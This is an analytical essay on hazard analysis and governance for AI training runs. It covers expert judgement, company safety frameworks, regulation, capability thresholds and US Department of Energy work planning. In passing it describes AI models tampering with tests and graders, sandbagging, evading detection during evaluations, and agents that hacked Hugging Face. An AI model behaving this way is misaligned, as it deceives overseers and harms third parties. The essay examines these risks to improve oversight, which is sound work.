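Safety professionals miss hazards too. *Training the eyes not just the memory*, published by the training company SafetyNow, cites research by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health in which professionals accurately identified only 61% of the hazards in a test. In a related study using panoramic pictures of mines, experience and familiarity with a hazard affected performance, but even the professionals missed some hazards.

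Prompts should also help people who review the plan for a training run. A team could ask in turn what the model can reach, what it can change, whom it can contact and what earns it a high score. But energy is a good prompt in construction because most physical injuries involve it. AI developers don't have a list of prompts that is as short and well tested.

### Testing Cooke's weights

Experts who estimate probabilities also need checking. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, reviewed 33 professional studies that had used Cooke's Classical Model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. For the rest, the gap between their stated probabilities and the true answers was too large to put down to chance. A company that consults a single expert without testing them first therefore runs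 a considerable risk of relying on inaccurate probabilities.

Cooke's remedy is to weight experts by their results on seed questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared the weighted estimates with an average that counts every expert equally. The weighted estimates did better in 32 of the 33 studies.

Critics objected that the analysts had used the same seed questions to choose the weights and to judge the results, which could make the results look better than they were. Ideally, researchers would test the judgements against the true answers to the study's main questions, but those answers seldom become available.

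The usual substitute is cross-validation, in which the analyst calculates the weights from some of the seed questions and tests them on the others. With ten questions, for example, the analyst might use eight to set the weights and two to test them, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) notes that various researchers began splitting the questions this way after Cooke's university published its collection of studies in 2008.

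Colson and Cooke did the same and found that weighted estimates still beat the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies statistical accuracy by precision. If the two approaches were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times. The advantage came from precision, because the weighted estimates were considerably narrower but somewhat less statistically accurate. A developer may therefore prefer the simple average when it needs a range it can rely on, and has more reason to use the weights when it needs a narrow estimate.

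Cooke invented the method and helped to evaluate it, so independent tests deserve particular attention. But the method has a long practical record. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key aid to decisions during the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat between 1995 and 2018. Volcanologists there could compare their forecasts with what the volcano did, year after year.

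### Forecasts of AI progress

AI experts have a short public record as forecasters, and so far they have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents a survey from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction.

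In November and December 2025, the institute asked experts what the best AI system would score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Under the institute's rules, the final result for 2026 can't be lower than that, so the median forecast for 2026 was at least 19 percentage points too low.

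The error looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A prediction of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the median expert was wrong by three. One small test proves little by itself, but a systematic bias is more likely because the institute had already found that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

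Because of this bias, if a research team isolates its coding agent just well enough for the abilities it expects in the final week, the isolation will probably be too weak. The team should plan for a model much more capable than its central forecast, and test the model during the run to see whether it exceeds even that level.

It is much weaker evidence about hazard identification, because the institute wrote the question and the experts only had to supply a number. Someone could foresee that models would tamper with their tests and still be wrong by years about when they would pass a benchmark. An excellent forecaster might know nothing about graders or sandboxes, and would be a poor choice to search for their weaknesses. To find out whether its reviewers can identify hazards, a company has to test them on that task.

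### Disagreement between experts

AI experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the variation in the experts' forecasts across all their questions, and found that about half came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On that programming test, the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, while the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%.

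A company that asks only one expert therefore sees about half of the variation in opinion. If Murphy and colleagues' figure refers to variance, the usual statistical measure of spread, the full range of opinion is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own range. Asking several people separately reveals the rest at little expense.

Averaging reviewers' answers can hide the most useful part, which is their disagreement. If four reviewers put the chance of an incident at 2% and a fifth puts it at 40%, the average is just under 10%, which none of them believes. The fifth reviewer may have misread the plan or may have noticed a decisive fact that the others missed. The organiser should ask why the estimates differ before averaging them, much as the organisers of the ammonia-plant exercise looked for the assumptions behind the teams' estimates.

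### Employers and deadlines

Accurate expert judgement does not help if someone overrules it to meet a schedule. Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the evening before the shuttle's last launch, in January 1986, the company's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather because they feared that cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

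The engineers had judged the danger correctly, so a test of their accuracy would not have predicted the failure. But we can't learn from case histories like this how often pressure changes a decision, because investigators study launches that end in disaster, and rarely those where managers overruled a worried engineer and nothing went wrong.

Excluding everyone with a stake in the result would usually exclude the people who know most about a new model, because they work for its developer. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders have commercial reasons to make large claims, but they also see models before anyone else. An outside reviewer's independence is not much use without access to the same evidence.

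A company could measure how deadlines affect its own reviewers by giving the same plan to two groups, telling only one that the computers are booked for Monday, and comparing the hazards they list and the risks they estimate. On real runs, reviewers could record their risk estimates privately before the research team explains its schedule. If the estimates regularly fall after that conversation and the team has given no new facts about the run, the company should base its decision on the earlier estimates.

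## What AI laws, standards and company frameworks fix in writing

A lawmaker can decide what the law requires before people act, or leave a court to decide afterwards. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, compared the two approaches in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a precise rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed sets a broad goal. Kaplow calls the second kind of law a "standard", which is confusing in a field with many written standards.

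A precise rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out the right speed in advance. A broad goal costs more each time anyone uses it, because every driver, lawyer and judge has to work out what it means in the case at hand. The rule is therefore the better investment when the same situation comes up often:

uses needed to justify a rule = extra cost of writing it ÷ saving per use

Suppose an AI developer needs 400 hours to write and test a precise isolation rule, then one hour to check each training run against it. A broad requirement for "adequate isolation" takes 40 hours to write and ten hours to apply to each run. The precise rule takes 360 more hours at the start but saves nine hours per run, so it saves time overall after 40 runs. A company that starts hundreds of similar runs a year should write the precise rule. But if each new model makes the old rule obsolete after 30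 runs, the broad requirement would take less time.

Frontier AI changes quickly. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start with high-level principles, have regulators closely monitor how developers follow them, and write more specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. They also want governments to build regulators' expertise urgently. The plan depends on that expertise, because developers can interpret a principle however they like if no official knows enough to disagree.

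A broad goal also leaves developers unsure of their duties until a court rules. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither law contains a rule about sandboxes or monitors. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given the flawed environment in which OpenAI chose to test its models. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the case goes to judgment, the court will have to decide with hindsight which safeguards OpenAI should have had in July, and other developers may then treat the decision as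 a rule.

### Who writes the requirements

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

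California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

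Both states will therefore enforce a document that the company wrote itself. This lets legislators act without designing safeguards for training runs, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. A commitment to "appropriate" testing, for example, is much harder to break than a commitment to test every model for 200 hours.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its framework under the California law and publicly summarizes its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI writes that its risk assessments "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and that it "may solicit and obtain" advice from outside experts. A regulator would struggle to prove a breach of either sentence. The flexible wording also has a legitimate reason, because the text has to cover models that don't exist yet. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026)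 called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

General standards give organisations even more freedom. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for assessing risks and follows it, but not how many hazards the process finds. ISO/IEC 23894 and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both offer guidance on managing AI risks.

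Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The documents settle some steps of hazard analysis much more firmly than others:

| Document | Hazards to look for | Method of analysis | Acceptable risk | Safeguards |
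|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four named categories, plus a structured search for others | Evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates, with details left to the developer | Developer sets measurable tiers and a safety margin | Developer's choice, with more detailed requirements for security |
| California's SB 53 | Listed ways a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage | Developer's choice, which it must publish | Developer's own thresholds | Developer's choice, which it must publish |
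| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation's own list | A process that gives comparable results when repeated | Organisation's own criteria | A reference list, with reasons for anything left out |
| NIST framework | Suggested questions about how people will use the system | Suggested measurements | No limit | Suggested responses |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Three tracked categories, with five criteria for adding others | Automated tests and deeper investigations | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds | Whatever will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
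| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 (2026) | Severe misuse, and harm from the model's own conduct | Regular Risk Reports | Anthropic's argument in each report | A public roadmap of planned safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Early-warning evaluations | Company review of a safety case | Recommended security levels, with other safeguards chosen case by case |

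### Hazards on and off the list

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. A capability has to meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified.

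The second criterion is strange for a list of dangers, because a hazard can be real before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI has a practical reason for it, since a threshold is useless without a test. But because of this criterion, OpenAI put several worrying capabilities, including sandbagging, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, in a separate group of "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. A company that checks only its tracked list before approving a model could easily neglect these capabilities.

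A law can make a company address a risk that its own framework leaves out. In 2025 OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as one of its four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so OpenAI's 2026 document covers it. The document has three capability tiers for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand, which may be true of influence campaigns because they depend on who is using the model and how. The law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's document but did not provide a good way to measure it.

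In the tiers for loss of control, a model reaches the second tier partly by being able to evade detection reliably across a variety of evaluation methods, so it might also hide its abilities from the evaluation that is supposed to place it there. A low score could then mean that the model belongs in the first tier, or that it belongs in the second and hid its abilities. The analysts need other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in settings that give no sign of being a test.

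These categories of severe harm are little help in finding the hazards of a single job, such as a grader that accepts altered tests. The 2026 framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. Separately, OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

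### Applying a capability threshold

Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold can take a lot of judgement, even though the answer is yes or no. One example is the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's 2026 framework. A model reaches it if, with tools but "without human intervention", it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks at every level of severity. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a goal.

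Imagine that a developer tests a model on 40 well-protected systems, and it breaks into nine. The reviewers still have to decide:

- whether nine counts as "many";
- whether copies of systems in a laboratory are close enough to "real-world critical systems", since nobody can safely attack a working power grid;
- whether the model qualifies if all nine flaws were moderate ones;
- whether it acted "without human intervention" if an engineer twice restarted a program that had crashed;
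- how much time and computing power the test should have allowed, because twice as many attempts might have produced 14 successes.

Two competent reviewers could read the same clause and the same results, answer these questions differently and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the rule. Most of the disagreement would disappear if the developer chose the systems, the time allowed and the number of successes before the test. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance for its automated evaluations, as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. Its framework doesn't give those levels, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

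OpenAI applied this kind of threshold to its model Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Read literally, this is looser than "without human intervention", because a person could still guide some of the steps, though it may just be simpler wording for the public. The engineer who restarted the program would matter if the test were "without human intervention", but not under the looser wording.

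The August announcement shows how a written rule can be useful. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single capability test as the minimum the model can do, since better tools or instructions may bring out more. Reviewers still have to use judgement, but these principles lead them to favour caution when they are unsure. In Astra's case, OpenAI gave its warning 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. It is still unclear how sure reviewers must be before ruling something out. One might accept a 10% chance of being wrong, and another only 1%.

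### How much risk is acceptable

Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds enough safeguards. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four categories, but it doesn't publish a maximum for either. It weighs the evaluations, the safeguards and a safety margin, then documents why it considers the risk acceptable. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, can compare an estimate with a published limit on the risk of death.

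*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 edition, approves of the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because one reviewer could accept a monitor that catches 90% of attacks, another could insist on 99.9%, and both could claim that they had "sufficiently" minimised the risk.

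A number alone would not be enough, because developers lack the data to show that a monitor will catch 99.9% of new attacks. They could more easily agree on the evidence each reviewer must see, such as how many hours red-teamers spent trying to defeat the monitor and what access they had. OpenAI has since asked for something similar. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company's call for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards".

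OpenAI's written justification for each model must include the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it, which is one of the framework's best requirements. If a developer accepts a model because it has no internet access, the record should show that a network connection would reopen the decision. An engineer who adds a connection six months later then has a clear reason to ask for another review.

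The framework is most precise about dates and paperwork. OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. The company must reassess the whole framework at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. An official can verify all of this without knowing much about AI. The exception for a planned release looks the weakest, since the new model may be late and the old one may stay in use long after the new one appears.

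### When competitors take more risk

Some written commitments depend on what other companies do. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not increase. The rationale is that a strict safeguard achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a competitor.

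A company could usually claim to have met the condition, because once a dangerous model is available, almost any further release adds only a little risk. Suppose two developers have the same clause, and the first relaxes its safeguards because of a third company's release. The second can then cite both that release and the first developer's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own. Each step may add little risk, but after several of them everyone has weaker safeguards than they originally promised. A stricter version of the clause would require an outside body to confirm that the competitor's model is as dangerous as the company believes.

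Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that version 3.0 dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

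Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since one company's pause doesn't stop its competitors. But the revised policy lets Anthropic continue when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. The old pledge at least let outsiders say when the company had broken its word.

OpenAI nevertheless paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, although no rule forced it to. It did so at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The title of the Transformer article therefore went too far. A voluntary pause can work, but the people who start it can also end it, and nobody outside the company can hold them to a condition they never wrote down.

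### Rewriting the frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally had four levels, called Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 edition kept only High and Critical, because those levels led to specific commitments. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, concedes that every decent model would be at least Medium anyway, but argues that the lower levels helped people think about how dangerous different models were. Removing them was a small but real loss. A rating below High can't trigger a safeguard, but if a model rises from Low to the top of Medium in six months, the company has useful warning that it should start building one.

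In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules because of the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. The new version is to include regular monitoring and stronger protection against dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that people could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

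OpenAI did not appear to have published the new edition by the start of December. Its engineers have had to follow stricter requirements since August, while the public document still describes the old approach. Changing the requirements before the document is probably right in an emergency, because engineers can fix a sandbox faster than a committee can agree on a text. But the longer the document stays out of date, the less outsiders can tell about the rules in force.

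A company can loosen its own framework as well as tighten it. Several senior officials and the Safety Advisory Group may propose changes to OpenAI's 2026 framework, and the company's legal team oversees the process. The company presents material changes to a board committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". No outsider has a vote, and the published record of changes may be the only way for others to notice that a commitment has become weaker.

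### A shared limit on capability

If every company fears that the others will relax their rules, a common limit is an obvious remedy. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one that uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible successor, and the tester notes the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

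log-perplexity = −(sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities) ÷ number of tokens

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the logarithms add up to −2.30 and the log-perplexity is 0.77. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% in that range.

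Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, after which capabilities might improve faster than monitoring and safety (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026).

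This is much closer to a speed limit than the cyber clause is. A computer can calculate the number, and nobody has to decide what "many" means. But someone still has to judge which text to use for the test. OpenAI took its figures from its own internal code, which other companies can't use, and a competitor's model might score worse on that code because it wasn't trained on OpenAI's programming style. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08, so a modest difference between test sets could affect the score more than a whole generation of progress. A common limit would need a common text that no developer had used in training, and someone independent to keep it secret.

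Pachocki acknowledges this and other weaknesses. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to success at particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Models also become more capable when they reason in writing before they answer, and this doesn't lower their perplexity. The last weakness is serious for the coding-agent run. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to plan an attack, test each step and try again, while its predictions of ordinary text hardly changed. The developer would then have a much more dangerous agent but still be within the limit. Pachocki would combine perplexity with "other measurements", and for runs like this one the developer would have to rely mainly on those.

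Developers would also have to interpret the milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another program checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Developers who had agreed to wait for a better monitor could easily disagree about whether they had one.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* turned the idea into two principles. There should be evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The company wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, and accepts that interpreting the measurements will take some judgement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

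In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right about the first principle for now, because a limit that can evolve and has no number doesn't yet rule anything out. The second principle could have more force, since the developer would have to prove its safeguards adequate before going further. Its effect depends on who judges the proof, and little will change if each company judges its own.

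### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might take on this task. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) gives its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety promises and help developers test models before release. The companies had not decided whether it should also assess models itself.

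Benchmarks of this kind could fill the largest gap in the company frameworks. The authority could specify how many hours of red-teaming a "sufficient" safeguard needs, or how many successful attacks count as "many". It would also see more cases than any one company, so under Kaplow's reasoning it could justify writing rules that a single developer would use too rarely to be worth the effort.

The plan grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight and now reportedly plan a body of their own. Such a body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public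 to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules. The AI authority would have no such supervisor, and a developer that disliked a benchmark could presumably leave.

Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but disputes who should write them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

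Gomez has a point about incentives, because a large company can afford a test that would bankrupt a small one. But large companies also have the most experience with the models concerned, and Hassabis expects that industry would have to provide most of the money for testing. The authority could reduce the conflict by publishing the evidence for each benchmark and scaling its requirements to a model's capabilities instead of its developer's size. It could also give smaller developers and independent experts seats on the committee that sets the thresholds.

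## Planning single jobs at United States nuclear sites and laboratories

A standards body could write common rules for AI developers, but someone would still have to apply them to each training run. The US Department of Energy has worked on a similar problem since 1996. Its contractors run nuclear weapons plants, clean-up projects and research laboratories, so the same safety requirements have to suit a plumber replacing a valve and a chemist trying a new reaction. Inspectors have reviewed the results several times, and some of the work they watched was research, which is closer to AI development than routine maintenance is.

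### The five-step cycle

The department calls its approach Integrated Safety Management. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Work Planning and Control* (2019) lists the five steps that its contracts require:

1. Define the work.
2. Identify and analyse its hazards.
3. Develop safeguards and put them in place.
4. Do the work within those safeguards.
5. Check how well the safeguards worked, and improve them.

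The steps apply to a whole site, a building and a single job. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the federal body that oversees safety at the department's defence nuclear sites. Its 2012 review, *Integrated Safety Management at the Activity Level*, likens the safety approval of a building to a licence to operate. That approval doesn't settle whether a particular job may start, just as an AI company's framework doesn't settle whether a particular run may start.

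The contracts set the order of the steps but leave the method to the contractor. Small differences in a contractor's own documents can matter. At the waste tanks at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State, the contractor described the second step only as "identify hazards", leaving out the analysis. The board's staff concluded that this directly led people there to list hazards without analysing them.

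### One job from start to finish

Suppose workers need to replace a leaking pump in a laboratory that handles radioactive liquids. The example is invented, but its steps follow practices that the department's reviewers describe.

A work planner first visits the pump with the mechanic who will replace it. The planner writes down each task, from shutting off the power to lifting out the old pump, and what the job excludes, which here is cutting any pipes or bolts.

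The planner then screens the job by answering a few questions about how complex and hazardous the work is. A qualified plumber could repair an office tap without further planning. The pump needs a full analysis because the mechanic has to open a contaminated system. Vague categories make screening unreliable. In 2009 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff found that planners at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina rated work by severity and frequency, but had no criteria for telling "high" from "medium".

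For the job hazard analysis, the planner goes through the tasks in order:

| Task | Hazard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the motor | The mechanic touches a live wire | The mechanic locks the switch open, keeps the key and tests for voltage |
| Drain the pump | Radioactive liquid splashes | A closed hose carries the liquid to a sealed container |
| Undo the bolts | Contaminated dust escapes | A plastic tent with filtered ventilation surrounds the pump |
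| Lift out the pump | The pump falls | The crew uses a hoist and keeps clear of the load |

Each safeguard is tied to a task, so the mechanic knows what to do and when. Many real documents are vaguer. In 2019, the U.S. Department of Energy's reviewers found some with only the instruction to "use appropriate PPE" (personal protective equipment), so workers had to look elsewhere to find out which equipment they needed.

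An electrician, a radiation specialist and an industrial hygienist, who deals with harmful exposures at work, then review the analysis. They should do this together because their safeguards can interfere with each other. For example, the tent that contains the dust may leave no room for the hoist. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that sites often sent an electronic form from one specialist to the next instead, which makes such conflicts harder to spot.

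Who authorises the job depends on the hazard. A laboratory manager or lead researcher can approve much ordinary research, while work in a nuclear facility needs approval from more senior people. For the pump, the facility manager approves the plan. On the day, the shift supervisor checks the job against other work in the building, releases it, and then briefs the crew. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Work Planning and Control* (2022) describes a "reverse briefing" at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, in which the supervisor asks the questions and the workers answer them. This makes it more likely that the supervisor will notice if a mechanic has misunderstood the plan.

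Halfway through, the mechanic finds that the bolts have rusted solid and wants to cut them with a grinder. Grinding makes sparks and throws contaminated dust into the air. The analysis doesn't cover the sparks or that much dust, so the mechanic has to stop. The planner adds the new task, the specialists review it, and the supervisor authorises the work again. Afterwards the crew reports the rusted bolts so that the planner can allow for them on the next pump.

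### Work without a written analysis

A full analysis of every job would often take longer than the job, so contractors exempt some work. Under "skill of the craft", qualified tradespeople do familiar work without additional written instructions. "Skill of the researcher" applies the same idea to trained laboratory staff doing low-hazard work. In both cases the organisation relies on people's training and experience instead of a written analysis.

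The exemption is safe only if its limits are well chosen. In 2010 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff visited the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for nuclear waste in New Mexico. They found that its contractor let people troubleshoot and rebuild equipment without written instructions. Troubleshooting is poorly suited to an exemption because nobody knows what the work will involve until they find the fault. A contractor at Hanford gave examples of exempt work but set no limit, and left each decision to the responsible manager. The board's staff objected in 2008 and found the same problem when they returned in 2010.

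Skilled people can also make mistakes in their own trade. In September 2009 an experienced, qualified electrical worker at a Savannah River power house suffered burns after ignoring required safety practices. Investigators found that shortcuts had become accepted there, and that the site relied too heavily on its electrical workers as "the single line of defense" for identifying safeguards. Taking a shortcut many times without injury gives a worker the kind of misleading feedback that Kahneman and Klein warn about, and may leave that worker more confident in the shortcut than a beginner would be.

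Exempting research from detailed paperwork has proved harder than exempting trade work. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2019 review found that five of six laboratories had no effective process for letting skilled researchers do low-hazard work with minimal paperwork. Reviewers saw people doing such work who did not know about possible exposures, such as welding fumes, or about the safeguards they were supposed to use. In 2022 the department reported similar difficulties at five of seven sites. None of the three research laboratories in that group had fully succeeded in applying the minimal-paperwork approach to research.

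A likely reason is that a trade consists largely of recurring tasks. A pipefitter's qualification covers much the same work at every site, while a doctorate in chemistry doesn't show that someone knows the hazards of a new experiment. The 2019 reviewers also point out that a researcher who knows an experiment may recognise its hazards even from a vague description, but an occasional user or a student is less likely to.

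Both reviews recommend a more limited exemption. A laboratory should list the routine jobs for which a skilled person can skip the long document, and even those jobs should have some hazard analysis and a briefing before work starts. Oak Ridge National Laboratory already requires a safety review of all work, whatever its hazard level. Researchers at Savannah River's laboratory take practical tests to show they have the skills a task requires.

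### One plan for many jobs

Contractors also save time by reusing plans. In spring 2003, workers at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, were dismantling gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, they used the same standard plan for every glovebox. It listed ordinary industrial hazards such as heavy loads and falls from scaffolding. Unlike the others, one glovebox stood upright, was hard to see into, and held some material that could burn. The standard plan may have suited the others well, but nobody had checked whether it suited this glovebox. Workers cut a hole in it for ventilation, and a large fire followed.

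A general plan is even less suitable for an experiment that nobody at the laboratory has done before. In January 2010 a postdoctoral researcher at Los Alamos, working under a generic work document, tried to repeat an experiment from a published paper, and material in an oven reacted violently. The hazard analysis had been informal and incomplete, and nobody had formally released the work to begin.

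In 2019 U.S. Department of Energy reviewers found that documents covering a wide range of research were still a problem because they pooled the hazards and safeguards of many experiments, and readers often couldn't tell which ones applied to a given experiment. At three laboratories the documents were so unwieldy that researchers seldom consulted them except when training newcomers or during compulsory annual reviews. Oak Ridge kept its broad documents but required a short separate analysis for each experiment.

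At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, specialists approve hazard analyses of common tasks, which a planner can insert into the plan for a new job. The planner still has to analyse whatever is new about the job and how its tasks affect each other, but doesn't have to repeat the analysis of a common task such as using a ladder. Reusing analyses of single tasks is probably a better way to save time than reusing the analysis of a whole job, because it is easier to check that a single task is the same as before.
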